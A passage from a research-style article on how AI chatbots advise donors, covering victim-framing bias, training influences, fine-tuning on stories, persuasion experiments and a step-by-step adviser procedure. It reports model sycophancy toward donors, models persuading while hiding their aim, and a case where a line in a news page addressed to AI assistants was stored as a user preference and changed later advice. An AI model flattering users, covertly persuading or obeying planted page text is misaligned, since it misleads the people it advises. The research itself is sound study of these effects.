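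The largest models tended to penalise people the most for being to blame for their own need, in line with surveys of whom people think deserves help. Lukk doesn't treat this as a virtue. The study covers individuals, not charities, but a similar judgement could affect advice about organisations. If it did, a model would favour a children's hospital over an addiction clinic with the same impact per dollar, and a tester who checked only for race and gender bias would miss the reason.

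Models also respond to how an appeal presents its beneficiaries. People sometimes give more to one named victim than to a large group described only with statistics, a tendency called the identifiable victim effect. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) tested 16 models for this effect in ten experiments, with 51,955 answers in total. In the basic experiment, a model had $5 and read about either a child with a name, age and story or millions of people short of food. The question was sometimes how much the model would give and sometimes how much a person should give.

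On average, the models gave $4.06 to the named child and $3.79 to the group. Eight of the 16 models gave significantly more to the child, and two to the group. The table shows results for some of the models.

| Model | Named child | Statistical group |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 |
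| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 |

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.2 lean in opposite directions even though OpenAI made both, so a tester can't infer a model's leaning from its developer. Gemini 2.5 Flash always gave the maximum, so any preference it has would not show in the results. The 5-cent difference for Claude Opus 4.6 may be due to chance.

Raiyan estimates that the average effect is about twice as large as the one a review of human studies found for single victims. However, a large replication with people found no effect when donations were hypothetical, so the human benchmark is in doubt.

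Asking the models to reason step by step about the situation, what the donation would do and the best use of the money nearly tripled the effect. Only instructions to reason about lives saved per dollar and total welfare reliably removed it. Raiyan also reports that donations did not change with the number of victims, which ranged from one to three million. The $5 limit left little room for donations to vary, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a model that mentions impact has taken numbers into account.

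This effect can distort a comparison between causes even when the model has no preference among them. If a donor pastes in a food bank's appeal about a single mother and a malaria charity's page of mortality figures, some models will favour the food bank because of its story. A tester comparing causes should therefore describe them all in the same style.

### Evidence or familiar text

Evidence of cost-effectiveness explains only part of the leaning towards global health. The Against Malaria Foundation, the charity that came up most reliably in January, has unusually good evidence behind it. But the average score fell by about half when the question was about Africa rather than the world. A model that went by the evidence should have brought up malaria nets at least as readily for Africa, because much of the work that GiveWell recommends takes place there.

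A lack of evidence also does not easily explain the answers about animals. When the testers asked why farmed animals had received so little attention, all three models gave credible figures on the scale of the problem and cited relevant sources. They had this information but had not used it in their earlier answers. Jotautaitė and colleagues make a similar point about the statements in their study, which most models recognised as speciesist but judged acceptable.

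The six configurations that named AI risk can't have relied on the kind of evidence that supports bed nets, because nobody has trial results for preventing a catastrophe that hasn't happened. They may have relied instead on arguments about probabilities and stakes.

A better explanation for the overall pattern is the text that models learn from. Most people who write about where to give have a particular cause, place or person in mind. Effective altruists often write about the question in general, and they may have written a large share of the careful text on it. A model that reproduces the usual reply to a question would then sound like an effective altruist when the question is general, and like a typical charity website when the question mentions Africa or animals. The January scores follow this pattern, and adding a personal story to the question appears to have the same effect as mentioning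 Africa or animals.

Familiar text would also explain why competing companies' models resemble one another, since the companies train on much the same public writing. In an informal check after the May test, the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi gave similar answers to questions in English. DeepSeek suggested GiveWell's and Animal Charity Evaluators' funds by name.

The tester who ran the May test was not fully persuaded, because the question asked only where the model would give, not what would do the most good for the world. The model could have chosen something connected with AI or asked who had provided the money. It applied an impartial standard without being prompted to, which is a finding whatever the explanation. But the objection doesn't count against the explanation from training text, which predicts this default if most general writing about giving is impartial.

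Effective altruist writing can't be the only influence, because it discusses farmed animals at length and only three of the ten configurations mentioned animals. A far larger body of ordinary writing treats meat and farming as normal. Jotautaitė and colleagues speculate that this writing, along with training that rewards models for serving human preferences, produced the attitudes they found.

Web search can also make a model favour some causes, independently of its training. In the January exercise, ChatGPT based much of its answer about impactful charities on a single website of doubtful quality. The testers thought the site's descriptive web address and clear headings had made it easy to find. A leaning from search results could change within days, while one from training would last until the developer updates the model.

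### What developers train for

The tester concluded that developers probably had not trained their models to favour certain causes on purpose. Anthropic would be the most obvious developer to suspect, because people often associate it with effective altruism, but the tester judged that the tendency was no stronger in Claude than in ChatGPT or Gemini.

The tester's own scores are less clear than that. On the 0–3 scale, the three Claude configurations scored 3, 1 and 2, averaging 2. The GPT configurations averaged 1.3 and the Gemini ones 1. But the three Gemini scores were 0, 0 and 3, from settings that differed mainly in how much computation the model could use. If one model's scores can span the whole scale, a one-point gap between averages of three scores is too small to show a difference between companies.

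Only Grok's answer seemed to reflect its developer's stated aims. It emphasised space exploration and the search for truth, in line with xAI's mission, and ranked global health fourth. This single answer doesn't show whether xAI trained Grok to value those causes, whether it described them in Grok's hidden instructions, or whether much of the text about Grok mentions xAI alongside them.

Training can unintentionally change how a model gives. Raiyan compared two versions of Llama 3 70B, one with only the initial training on text and one that Meta had trained further to follow instructions. The gap between the named child and the group was 0.47 standard deviations in the first version and 1.38 in the second. The two versions may differ in other ways, and the smaller Llama models offered no usable comparison. Still, rewarding warm and helpful replies could plausibly strengthen a model's response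 to moving stories as a side effect, and it is just as possible that it changes which causes the model favours.

### Traits absorbed from characters

A model might also pick up opinions from people described in its training text, even when the text never presents those opinions as advice for an assistant. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) tests this by fine-tuning finished models, which means training them further, on a small set of short stories about human characters. The researchers then hold ordinary conversations with the model and check whether it has taken on a trait of the characters.

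In one experiment, researchers generated dialogues in which a character helps someone with a spreadsheet or comforts them through a hard time. They added narration that used posture and gesture to hint at how the helper felt about the task. The helper never stated a preference and always gave good advice. Kimi K2.6 originally chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 36% of the time. This rose to 66% after stories in which the helpers seemed to like spreadsheets and dislike emotional support, and fell to 16% after stories with the opposite hints. After neutral stories, it was 43%.

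Models were more likely to copy characters who resembled the assistant. When a polite, helpful character had one odd habit and a dismissive character had another, the model showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of later conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%.

The researchers then used this effect to find out what kind of person the assistant resembles. They wrote stories with a blank for the name of a university, and filled it with either an elite university such as Yale or a less selective one such as Middle Tennessee State. The stories were otherwise drawn from the same set. GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of characters linked to elite universities in 49.6% of conversations, compared with 21.7% for the others.

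The last experiment applied the method to moral priorities. In 6,000 stories, some characters argued for safeguarding future generations and others for helping people alive today. One version linked the elite universities with the future-focused characters, another linked them with the present-focused characters, and a baseline version assigned them at random. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each version four times. They then asked the models 16 open questions about moral priorities and had them choose between a future-focused and a present-focused charity in 24 fictional pairs. The charity figures give the average probability of choosing the future-focused charity.

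| Version of GPT-4.1 | Future-focused open answers | Future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

The universities did affect the answers. The choice of the future-focused charity differed by 27 percentage points depending on which side the characters from elite universities took, and the open answers differed by almost 34 points.

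Most of the change in the charity choices came from fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning on stories that favoured neither side raised the share of future-focused choices by about 53 percentage points, and linking the future-focused characters with elite universities added less than three more. Even the model trained on stories in which the elite-university characters argued for the present chose the future-focused charity almost three times as often as the original GPT-4.1. Without the model trained on neutral stories for comparison, a tester might have attributed the whole rise from 16.3% to 71.8% to the universities.

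It isn't clear why balanced stories had such a large effect. *Story Imprinting* also reports shifts after neutral stories in other experiments, such as a smaller one from 36% to 43% in the spreadsheet test. GPT-4.1's open answers hardly changed after the balanced stories, which suggests that fine-tuning changed how it handles a forced choice more than what it would argue for. The future-focused charities also had less certain results, so a model that had only become more willing to take risks would look more concerned about the future.

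The experiment shows that a developer could shift a model's choice between charities without writing any examples about donations, but not that this has happened in any model on the market. Unlike ordinary fiction, the stories each mentioned a branded mug, sweatshirt or similar object five to eight times. In a related test, the transfer was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories into text resembling normal training data.

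If the effect survives ordinary training, the views of people at elite universities would influence assistants more than their share of the text suggests. Effective altruism took shape at Oxford and recruited heavily at similar universities, so its views would be among those with extra influence. This is only a conjecture, and the simpler explanation from familiar text predicts some of the same leanings.

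Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a model about charities after each stage of its training. They would need a model whose training data and stages are all public, such as OLMo, which Lukk suggests for a similar question about equal splits. If the leaning towards global health is already there after the initial training on text, the later rewards can't have created it. Retraining the model without effective altruist writing would then show how much of the leaning depends on that writing, though the cost would probably limit the test to small models.

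## How advice changes in conversation and whether it moves donors

Donors who discuss a gift with a chatbot tend to mention a faith, a family event or a charity they already like, and they continue the conversation after the first reply. Most tests of donation advice leave out both the personal details and the later turns. After the May 2026 test of ten model configurations, readers tried their own versions of its question about giving money away. They ran most versions only once or twice and rarely scored the replies, so the results mainly suggest what a proper test should vary.

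### Faith, story and language

One reader asked Claude how to think about their "tzedakah obligations", the giving that Jewish law requires. Claude described the traditional order of family, the poor of one's own city, the wider Jewish community and then everyone else. It added that local giving rarely saves as many lives per dollar as malaria nets, and suggested keeping most of the money close to home while reserving a meaningful part for global charities. ChatGPT answered the same question with six options, including GiveWell's Top Charities Fund as part of a 10–20% share for high-impact global giving.

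Claude's advice on Muslim giving depended on the kind of gift. For sadaqah, which is voluntary, Claude suggested relief in Sudan and Gaza, cataract surgery and cash transfers. For zakat, which is obligatory, the reader reported that Claude treated religious rules as decisive and left out effective altruism. Effective altruist ideas took up about one paragraph in five or six of the replies that included them. The reader had given Claude standing instructions against flattery and hedging, and Claude knew that they lived in Berkeley, so another donor might have got a different mix of advice.

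A personal story seemed to change the advice more than a stated faith did. Another reader, writing as a parent whose son had just been to hospital, said they had realised that other parents had fewer options and asked whether there was anything they could do. Gemini's replies, over a couple of attempts, contained nothing resembling effective altruism. But this message never mentioned money and pointed towards families with injured children, so the story was not the only difference.

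The Catholic donor's answers sounded less like effective altruism than those in the main test, mostly because she used the free version of ChatGPT. A tester could easily conclude that the chatbots had adapted to her instead. But her question did not mention her faith, and the tester got nearly identical answers by typing it into the same free version. Part of the remaining difference came from her wording, since she addressed each chatbot by name and asked what it would "do with" the money instead of where it would give it.

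Asking in French or Spanish made no obvious difference to the answers from ChatGPT or Gemini, although answers to the same question varied noticeably between attempts. Nobody reported testing in Chinese, even with the Chinese models. The person who asked chatbots to distribute a million dollars, and found that they gave nothing to animals, had stayed logged out to avoid personalised answers, but another reader objected that logged-out users probably get the weakest models. The search company Ecosia's chatbot would have given most of the million to Ecosia's own reforestation projects, which reflects the operator more than the model.

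A proper test would change these details one at a time. The tester could write 24 versions of one question by varying the donor's faith (none, Jewish, Muslim or Catholic), the language (English, French or Chinese), and whether the hospital story is included. Collecting 40 replies to each version would give 960 per model, enough to reliably detect an effect of about nine percentage points or more from the story. The tester should use the same model version and keep memory switched off throughout.

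Research gives good reason to expect that a user's identity has some effect on the charity advice a model gives. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested models on medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. Markers of race, gender and age in the user's writing consistently influenced the answers, but the study did not test charity advice.

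How the tester signals the user's identity also matters. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports how often three models inferred from different cues that a user was Black. GPT-5.2 did so in 99.3% of cases when the user said so. When the only cue was a name, the figure ranged from 8.6% to 35.6%, and with cues from the conversation's context it was below 2% for all three models. A donation test that conveys the donor's background only through a name could therefore find no effect because the model didn't infer that background.

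A model can also infer the wrong religion from a donor's name. *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (2026), which examines financial advice, found that Arabic Christian names led to more Islamic framing than Western names did. A donor with such a name could get advice about zakat that is irrelevant to their religion. It makes sense to state the donor's faith in some versions of the question and only hint at it in others, because advice that changes after a hint depends on what the model infers about the donor.

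### An experiment with live advice

Maier and colleagues ran the most informative experiment so far on donation advice in conversation. Participants entered a lottery for a real £97 prize and decided how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision by text with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or to decide alone. Those who had a discussion knew whether they had been assigned an AI or a person. The final sample of 572 includes the human advisers, so only about 420 people made a donation decision.

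The model and the human advisers received similar instructions, which described the lottery and did not ask them to raise donations. People in the two advice groups named a provisional amount before the chat.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's words per chat | 525 | 65 | – |
| Adviser named an amount | 64% | 33% | – |
| Average amount, if named | £36.7 | £35.9 | – |
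| Adviser affirmed the donor's actions | 87% | 47% | – |
| Average final donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |

Donors rated ChatGPT as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It also shared more facts about the charity and gave reasons for its recommendations more often. However, donations did not differ significantly between the three groups.

That result is uncertain. People advised by ChatGPT gave £4.6 less on average than people who decided alone, with a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more. A sizeable increase is therefore unlikely, but the advice may have lowered donations by as much as a third. Maier and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were 2.4 times as likely if ChatGPT's advice had no effect compared with no advice, which is weak evidence, and 5.2 times as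 likely if ChatGPT and human advisers had the same effect.

Asking for a provisional amount may have contributed to the null result, since people may be reluctant to change a number they have just typed. The provisional amount strongly predicted the final one.

The 87% figure measures sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user. It includes both explicit approval and implicit approval, such as building advice on what the donor already planned. ChatGPT challenged donors outright in 0% of chats, and human advisers did so in 3%. The 87% is hard to interpret on its own, because donors often have a reasonable plan that an adviser can honestly endorse. Human advisers faced the same kind of donor and approved about half as often, but they also wrote far less, which gave them fewer chances to approve of anything.

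Donors noticed the agreement, and those advised by ChatGPT rated the advice as closer to their initial opinion than those advised by humans did. With both kinds of adviser, donors who perceived more agreement also perceived less manipulation (correlations of about −.4). Not feeling pushed is therefore poor evidence that the advice was independent of what the donor wanted to hear.

Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, even though they had been assured of it. The donation results stayed the same when Maier and colleagues looked only at pairs in which the donor believed it, or only at pairs in which both people did.

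### What a question asked alone can predict

Maier and colleagues also asked the model to make the decision with no donor in the conversation. It gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 queries when they prompted it as a participant, and did the same when they prompted it as an adviser. In live chats, it suggested giving 38% of the prize on average, so a tester who saw only the replies without a donor would have wrongly reported that the model tells people to give everything away.

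A rough calculation shows how far the conversation pulled the advice. Treat each suggestion as a weighted average of the model's stand-alone answer and the donor's own inclination, with weight w on the donor. The group without advice gave £30.4, which can stand in for that inclination:

36.7 = w × 30.4 + (1 − w) × 97.

This gives w ≈ .91, so the model's own answer would have counted for about a tenth, and even that may be an overestimate. The human advisers presumably had no fixed view that donors should give everything, yet their suggestions were almost as high. Both sets of instructions contained an example of someone who keeps £50 and donates £47, which could have drawn suggestions towards the middle. ChatGPT named an amount in only 64% of chats, perhaps mainly for donors who were unsure or already generous.

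Maier and colleagues conclude that a model's answers to isolated questions may not carry over to its advice in natural conversation. This is a serious problem for most of the evidence on donation advice. Slama and colleagues, for example, asked about pairs of organisations in standalone questions, and the forum testers mostly read first replies. Such tests can show that a model has a stable ranking, but not how much of that ranking remains once a donor has described a plan.

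However, this conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to a donor choosing from a shortlist of charities, because the choice in this experiment was between keeping money and giving it to one charity. Telling someone to give up an entire prize would seem intrusive to most people, so a model has an obvious reason to soften that advice when talking to a real person. Recommending malaria nets over a food bank, by contrast, costs the donor nothing extra. A model might soften its advice on how much to donate and still name the same charity nearly every time.

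The model might instead agree with whatever the donor leans towards, in which case its own ranking might hardly matter in conversation, except for donors who have no leaning. An experiment could test this by asking people to divide £97 among three charities before and after a chat. Researchers could then compare what the model suggested to people who initially favoured nets with what it suggested to those who initially favoured the food bank, to see how much it accommodated each group. If it readily approved the nets but raised questions about the food bank, it would be leaning towards the nets, and an overall agreement rate of 87% could hide that.

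### Instructing a model to persuade

A model can change where people donate when it is instructed to. In an experiment reported in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations* (White, Allen and colleagues, 2025), 1,952 people divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation. A conversation in which the model tailored its case for the malaria charity to the participant raised donations to that charity by 46.6%, and a fixed message written by a model raised them by 28.7%. These are relative increases, so if people in the control group had given the malaria charity 30 cents, for example, the conversation would have raised that to 44 cents.

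This design is closer to a donor's usual decision than the £97 lottery, because both options were charities and the donor was already loyal to one of them. A later account of the experiment, *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, reports slightly different figures (1,949 people and 45.9%). It attributes the result to evidence, arguing that donors do respond to facts about cost-effectiveness if they are compelling enough.

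Models have also moved money away from GiveWell, whereas in White and colleagues' study they moved it towards a charity that GiveWell recommends. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models promote real petitions from organisations such as Compassion in World Farming and the Woodland Trust, while hiding that the aim was to persuade. Afterwards, participants could direct money to the organisation behind the petition or to GiveWell. The conversations made them 11.3 percentage points more likely to stay with the organisation in one study and 6.1 points more likely to choose it in another. Both White's and Hackenburg's results followed the instructions given to the models, so neither reveals the models' own preferences.

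The petition studies also cast some doubt on whether evidence explains the effect on donors. Of eight persuasion strategies, supplying facts about the issue was the most effective at changing attitudes but the least effective at getting people to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 when the model could combine all the techniques. Signing a petition isn't the same as choosing a charity, but donors may not have acted on the facts in their conversations.

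In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The canvassers, who were paid £140 an hour, and Claude chatted by text with people who could donate any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus and Claude by 21.3.

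Text suits a model better than it suits people who normally work face to face, and £1 is easy to give away when it comes from the researchers. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1 and a new choice, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either kind of conversation. A finding from the political conversations in the same paper is more worrying for donors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation (r = .05) to whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

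Short appeals have much smaller effects. Caffier and colleagues tested social media posts for cancer charities, some written by GPT-4.5 and some by people. In the first experiment, model-written posts received an average of 14.2% of a ten-cent bonus, against 12.7% for posts by writers trained in behavioural science, a difference of 0.15 cents per post. In the second, where the human writers were laypeople writing for readers like themselves, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. Tailoring posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion helped only in the second experiment, and tailoring them to the wrong reader never helped, which is a risk whenever a model guesses a donor's background.

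The £97 lottery experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as Claude's for Save the Children. Twenty-one percentage points of the prize is about £20, and the experiment was large enough to reliably detect differences of around £8. The instructions most likely explain the contrast, since ChatGPT had no target charity and mostly endorsed what donors had in mind. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including the charity, the stakes and whether donors knew they were talking to a machine.

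Knowing that advice comes from AI may change its effect. Niu, Wang and colleagues found in *AI helps until you say it does* that fundraising letters written by AI or by people raised donations by similar amounts, but that the effect disappeared when readers learned that AI had been involved. Disclosure can't fully explain why ChatGPT's advice had no effect in the lottery, because advice from people had no effect either.

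### A small lean across many donors

Even advice that barely affects any one donor could move a lot of money if many people receive it. Suppose a million donors, each with $1,000, ask a model to choose among the malaria charity, the animal charity and the food bank, and one in ten follows the answer. The advice directs $100 million. If the model picked each charity equally often, each would get $33.3 million. If it picked the malaria charity three percentage points more often, that charity would get $36.3 million, and the other two would lose $1.5 million each.

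Human advisers have leanings too, but these tend to cancel out. Suppose each of the 100,000 donors who follow advice had a different human adviser, and the advisers' leanings for or against the malaria charity varied independently around zero. With a standard deviation of ten points, compared with the model's lean of three, their average lean would typically be about 10 ÷ √100,000 ≈ 0.03 points, which would move about $32,000. The model's lean moves almost a hundred times as much because every donor gets the same one. Using several companies' models would help only if their leanings differed, and the informal tests suggest that many of them lean towards global health.

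Whether this is harmful depends on the standard of neutrality. At GiveWell's average cost per life saved, the extra $3 million for nets would prevent about 545 deaths, which people who want advice to do the most good could welcome. People who want advice to follow each donor's values would object that a million people had asked about their own priorities and the advice nudged them towards someone else's.

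The amount depends heavily on how many donors follow the advice, which nobody has measured for choices between charities. One in ten is probably too high for now, since only 7% of donors in the December 2025 survey reported any influence from AI summaries. If one in a hundred follows it, the lean moves $300,000. The amount would also shrink if the model agreed with the user. If the model's own view counted for only a tenth of its advice, as in the rough calculation for the lottery, a three-point lean would fall to 0.3 points. Donors' existing habits would then decide nearly everything, including habits based on a mistaken belief about what a charity achieves.

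A lean of this size would be hard to detect in an experiment with donors. With one in ten donors following the advice, a three-point lean would shift an average of 0.3% of each gift, or $3 in $1,000. If gifts vary about as much as they did in the lottery, detecting that shift reliably would take around 109,000 people in each group. Detecting the lean in the model's own recommendations would take only about 2,000 replies, if the tester collects them from conversations like the ones donors have.

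## Giving and checking advice that follows the donor's values

Donors can't detect a lean in a model's advice that takes 2,000 replies to measure, so removing it is mostly up to developers. OpenAI's published rules come closest to the standard of following the donor's stated values. They include less guidance on what a model should do when the donor hasn't stated any values.

### What developers ask of their models

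OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version, compares the model to a high-integrity human assistant who helps people make their own best decisions and avoids "steering users with an agenda". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists another early rule, "Assume an objective point of view", among the defaults. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October version, adds that a model should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

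Under these rules, a model shouldn't promote a favourite charity to the $1,000 donor, and it has good reason to ask what the donor cares about. It can be objective about how much it costs to prevent a death with bed nets. But readers of the rules may disagree about what "objective" means when the question is whether neighbours have a stronger claim to help than strangers. One reader would expect the model to present both views, while an effective altruist might say that counting everyone equally is the objective view.

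Each rule also has a level of authority, which determines who can override it. The objectivity rule is a user-level default, so only an explicit instruction can override it. Rules at the lowest level, called guidelines, can also be overridden by hints from the context or the user's history. Asking "Which would you choose?" is arguably an explicit request for an opinion, while asking "Which should I choose?" is not. A model could therefore name a charity in reply to the first question, ask about the donor's values in reply to the second, and follow the rules both times.

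The operator's instructions outrank the donor's. If a charity builds an adviser on OpenAI's models and tells it to recommend only charities on its own list, the model should generally comply. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about such instructions and may not share the operator's goals. For ChatGPT, the company promises that customisation will not override any rule above the guideline level, which would protect the objectivity default. It encourages but doesn't require other companies to make the same promise.

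OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update to the document that clarifies how models should handle false premises, such as a donor's belief that the food bank saves the most lives. A larger revision on October 29, 2026, made human agency one of five core values and added guidance on memory and personalisation, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for Claude. *Value Leakage* notes that it covers how Claude should relate to the company and pursue moral values, and treats such documents as possible evidence of what a model values. A developer that deliberately gives a model moral values also has to decide when the model should keep them out of its advice. This is hard to decide for questions about charities because they are partly moral questions.

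Published rules describe how a developer wants its models to behave, but the models may behave differently. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### A procedure for an adviser

An adviser, whether a person or a model, can begin by asking what the donor values. For the $1,000 donor, it is enough to ask whether it matters where the people helped live and how much animals count. The wording should make every answer seem acceptable, unlike "Would you rather feed a neighbour or save a dying child?" Asking before the donor names a favourite probably helps, since ChatGPT endorsed what donors had in mind in most of the chats that Maier and colleagues studied. The adviser should then restate the answers so that the donor can correct them.

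Next, the adviser separates facts from value judgements. "Nets are the most effective option" combines the two, so the adviser should split it into an estimate of deaths prevented and a premise about which outcomes matter. GiveWell's figures don't cover the food bank in the donor's town, so the adviser should also admit that it has no comparable estimate for the food bank.

The adviser can then work out which option is better for donors with different values. At SoGive's ratio of 1,000 animals to one human life, the malaria charity is the better choice for donors who value one human life more than 1,000 animals, and the animal charity is better for those who value it less.

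Comparing the nets with the food bank takes more assumptions. GiveWell's unit of value is a doubling of one person's consumption for a year. If $1,000 of food raises one person's consumption by 5%, from $20,000 to $21,000, for a year, and equal percentage rises count equally, the food is worth log₂(1.05) ≈ 0.07 units. The nets are worth 134 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 24 units, using GiveWell's weight for a five-year-old's death. The food bank would be the better choice only if the donor valued a neighbour's gain at least about 350 times as much as a stranger's. If the food bank could turn $1,000 into $3,000 worth of food, that multiple would fall to about 120.

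Some donors will reject this calculation because they believe that neighbours come first, whatever the numbers. The adviser shouldn't treat that belief as an arithmetical mistake. The multiple is more useful to donors with a mild preference for their own town, who may not realise how strong that preference would have to be to change the result.

| What the donor believes | Option that wins | New fact that could change it |
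|---|---|---|
| Distance doesn't matter, and a life outweighs the suffering of 1,000 animals | Malaria charity | Nets cost far more per life saved than GiveWell estimates |
| Distance doesn't matter, and a life counts for less than that | Animal charity | Campaigns spare far fewer animals than SoGive assumes |
| People nearby come first | Food bank | Another local charity meets a more urgent need |
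| Leaving any of the three out would feel wrong | A split | One of the three can't use more money |

If the donor asks for a single choice, the adviser should name one, because listing conditions without naming a choice is another way of refusing. The choice follows from the donor's answers to the adviser's questions. If the donor hasn't answered any of them and still wants a name, the adviser has to state a premise, such as "if saving human lives matters most", so that the donor can see it and reject it.

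Finally, the adviser explains the recommendation, saying which parts rest on evidence, which on the donor's values and which on the adviser's own assumptions. Models are often wrong about what influenced them, so this explanation doesn't prove how the model reached its answer. The donor can test it by changing one of the stated reasons and checking whether the recommendation changes, as it should.

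### A sample exchange

The donor writes, "I have $1,000 to give. I'm choosing between a malaria charity, a charity for farmed animals and the food bank in my town. Which should I pick?"

A poor answer might read: "What a generous idea! All three do wonderful work, but the malaria charity is the most effective choice. Nets cost only a few dollars and save lives, so your money will go furthest there."

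This answer's claims about the price and purpose of nets are accurate. But "most effective" depends on an unstated judgement about animals, and "furthest" depends on the assumption that the donor doesn't mind where the money goes. The answer gives no facts about the other two charities, so the donor can't tell whether the model compared them.

A better answer might read: "That depends on your values. Does it matter to you whether the people you help live nearby? And how much do animals count for you, compared with people? GiveWell estimates that nets cost about $6 each, so $1,000 would pay for about 165, and that they prevent one death for every $5,500 donated. By SoGive's rough benchmark, the same $1,000 could prevent the suffering of 150 to 200 animals. I don't have a similar estimate for your food bank, but you could ask how much food it provides for $1,000."

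Suppose the donor replies that people matter much more than animals, that distance isn't very important, and that they only need one recommendation. The model could then write: "I'd choose the malaria charity. You put people first and don't mind much where they live, and there is good evidence that bed nets save lives. If you decide you'd rather help your own town first, I'd suggest the food bank instead."

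Both versions recommend the malaria charity, but in the second the donor can see that the recommendation depends on a view about distance, and that changing this view would change the recommendation.

### Which remedies work

The better answer explains the trade-off, which makes it longer, and some people have told their assistant to keep answers short. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested how such saved preferences affect later advice. In 20 of the 100 scenarios, the right option depended on the user's priorities, such as when choosing between two kinds of life insurance. With no style preference in memory, the five models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. With the note "Prefers short, simple answers" in memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 38% of answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 33% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 15%. A preference for short answers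 doesn't indicate which insurance suits someone, so the models were choosing on some other basis.

The effect was larger when a web page planted the preference. A user asked for a summary of a news article that contained one line addressed to AI assistants, and Gemini and DeepSeek saved the line as the user's wish for very short answers without warnings. In later conversations, Gemini decided for the user in 80% of answers and DeepSeek in 95%. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna never did so after reading the same page. A donor who asks an assistant to summarise a charity's website takes a similar risk. Cahyono planted only a preference about style, but a line claiming that the user prefers local charities could presumably enter memory in the same way and would bear directly on the choice of charity.

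Cahyono's most effective remedy was to produce the answer in two stages. The model first lists one to three points that the user must know, using the question and the relevant facts but not the user's profile. It then writes a simplified answer that must include those points. Cahyono tested this with a profile of an anxious user who likes short answers and a question that asked the model to keep it simple. The share of answers that decided for the user fell from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek, from 40% to 0% for Claude Haiku and from 35% to 5% for Gemini. Each percentage comes from only 20 answers, so the sizes of the reductions are uncertain, but all three are large.

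A simpler remedy was to instruct the models never to leave out information that could change the decision, and to say when they had cut details. The instruction mostly led them to state that something was missing. Across all 100 scenarios, 47% of DeepSeek's answers lacked a critical point with no remedy, compared with 31% with the instruction and 19% with the two-stage answer.

For donations, the first stage could list the facts and trade-offs without any profile, and the second could apply the values the donor has stated in the conversation. Leaving the values out of both stages would give every donor the same advice. It isn't clear how much donors would gain from the two-stage approach. When Cahyono had a model play the user and make a plan from each answer, the share of harmful or uninformed plans was between 20% and 23% in every condition. A human reader with less background knowledge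 than the model might depend more on what the answer includes.

Telling a model to be fair has had mixed results. In one *Value Leakage* experiment, coding agents scored texts labeled with the names of different models, although a single model had written them all. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, both gave higher scores to texts labeled with the names of more capable models. Telling the agents to rate fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. *Value Leakage* also found bias in models' estimates when the result decided whether a good or a bad cause would receive a donation, but the claude.ai system prompt (Anthropic's standing instructions to Claude in its own app) often greatly reduced it. A tester who omits a product's system prompt could therefore overstate the bias its users encounter.

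Hiding the names would have removed the label bias in both coding agents. A donor can do the same by pasting in descriptions of "charity A" and "charity B" with comparable figures. This works best when both charities work on the same cause, because a model would recognise malaria nets from any useful description but may not know which of two organisations distributes them.

A model asked to break a tie may not choose at random. When *Value Leakage* had models pick randomly between leisure activities for a user, several favoured the activities they had rated higher in separate conversations. They stayed biased even with access to a clock they could have used to randomise. A donor who is undecided between two charities would do better to toss a coin.

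According to Releasebot, OpenAI also updated GPT-6 on October 29, 2026 for free users, Go subscribers and people who aren't signed in, partly to reduce overly flattering language. A model can stop praising a donor's plan and still base all of its advice on that plan. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans did not change, so two donors who ask the same question may get differently worded advice.

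### Helping a group decide

A model can also assist donors without recommending anything. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), models led short discussions among people dividing a real donation budget of $7,200. The 879 participants worked in groups of three. In each of three rounds, they saw three charities from a list of nine, divided the money individually, discussed it by text for five minutes and divided it again. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the final payout.

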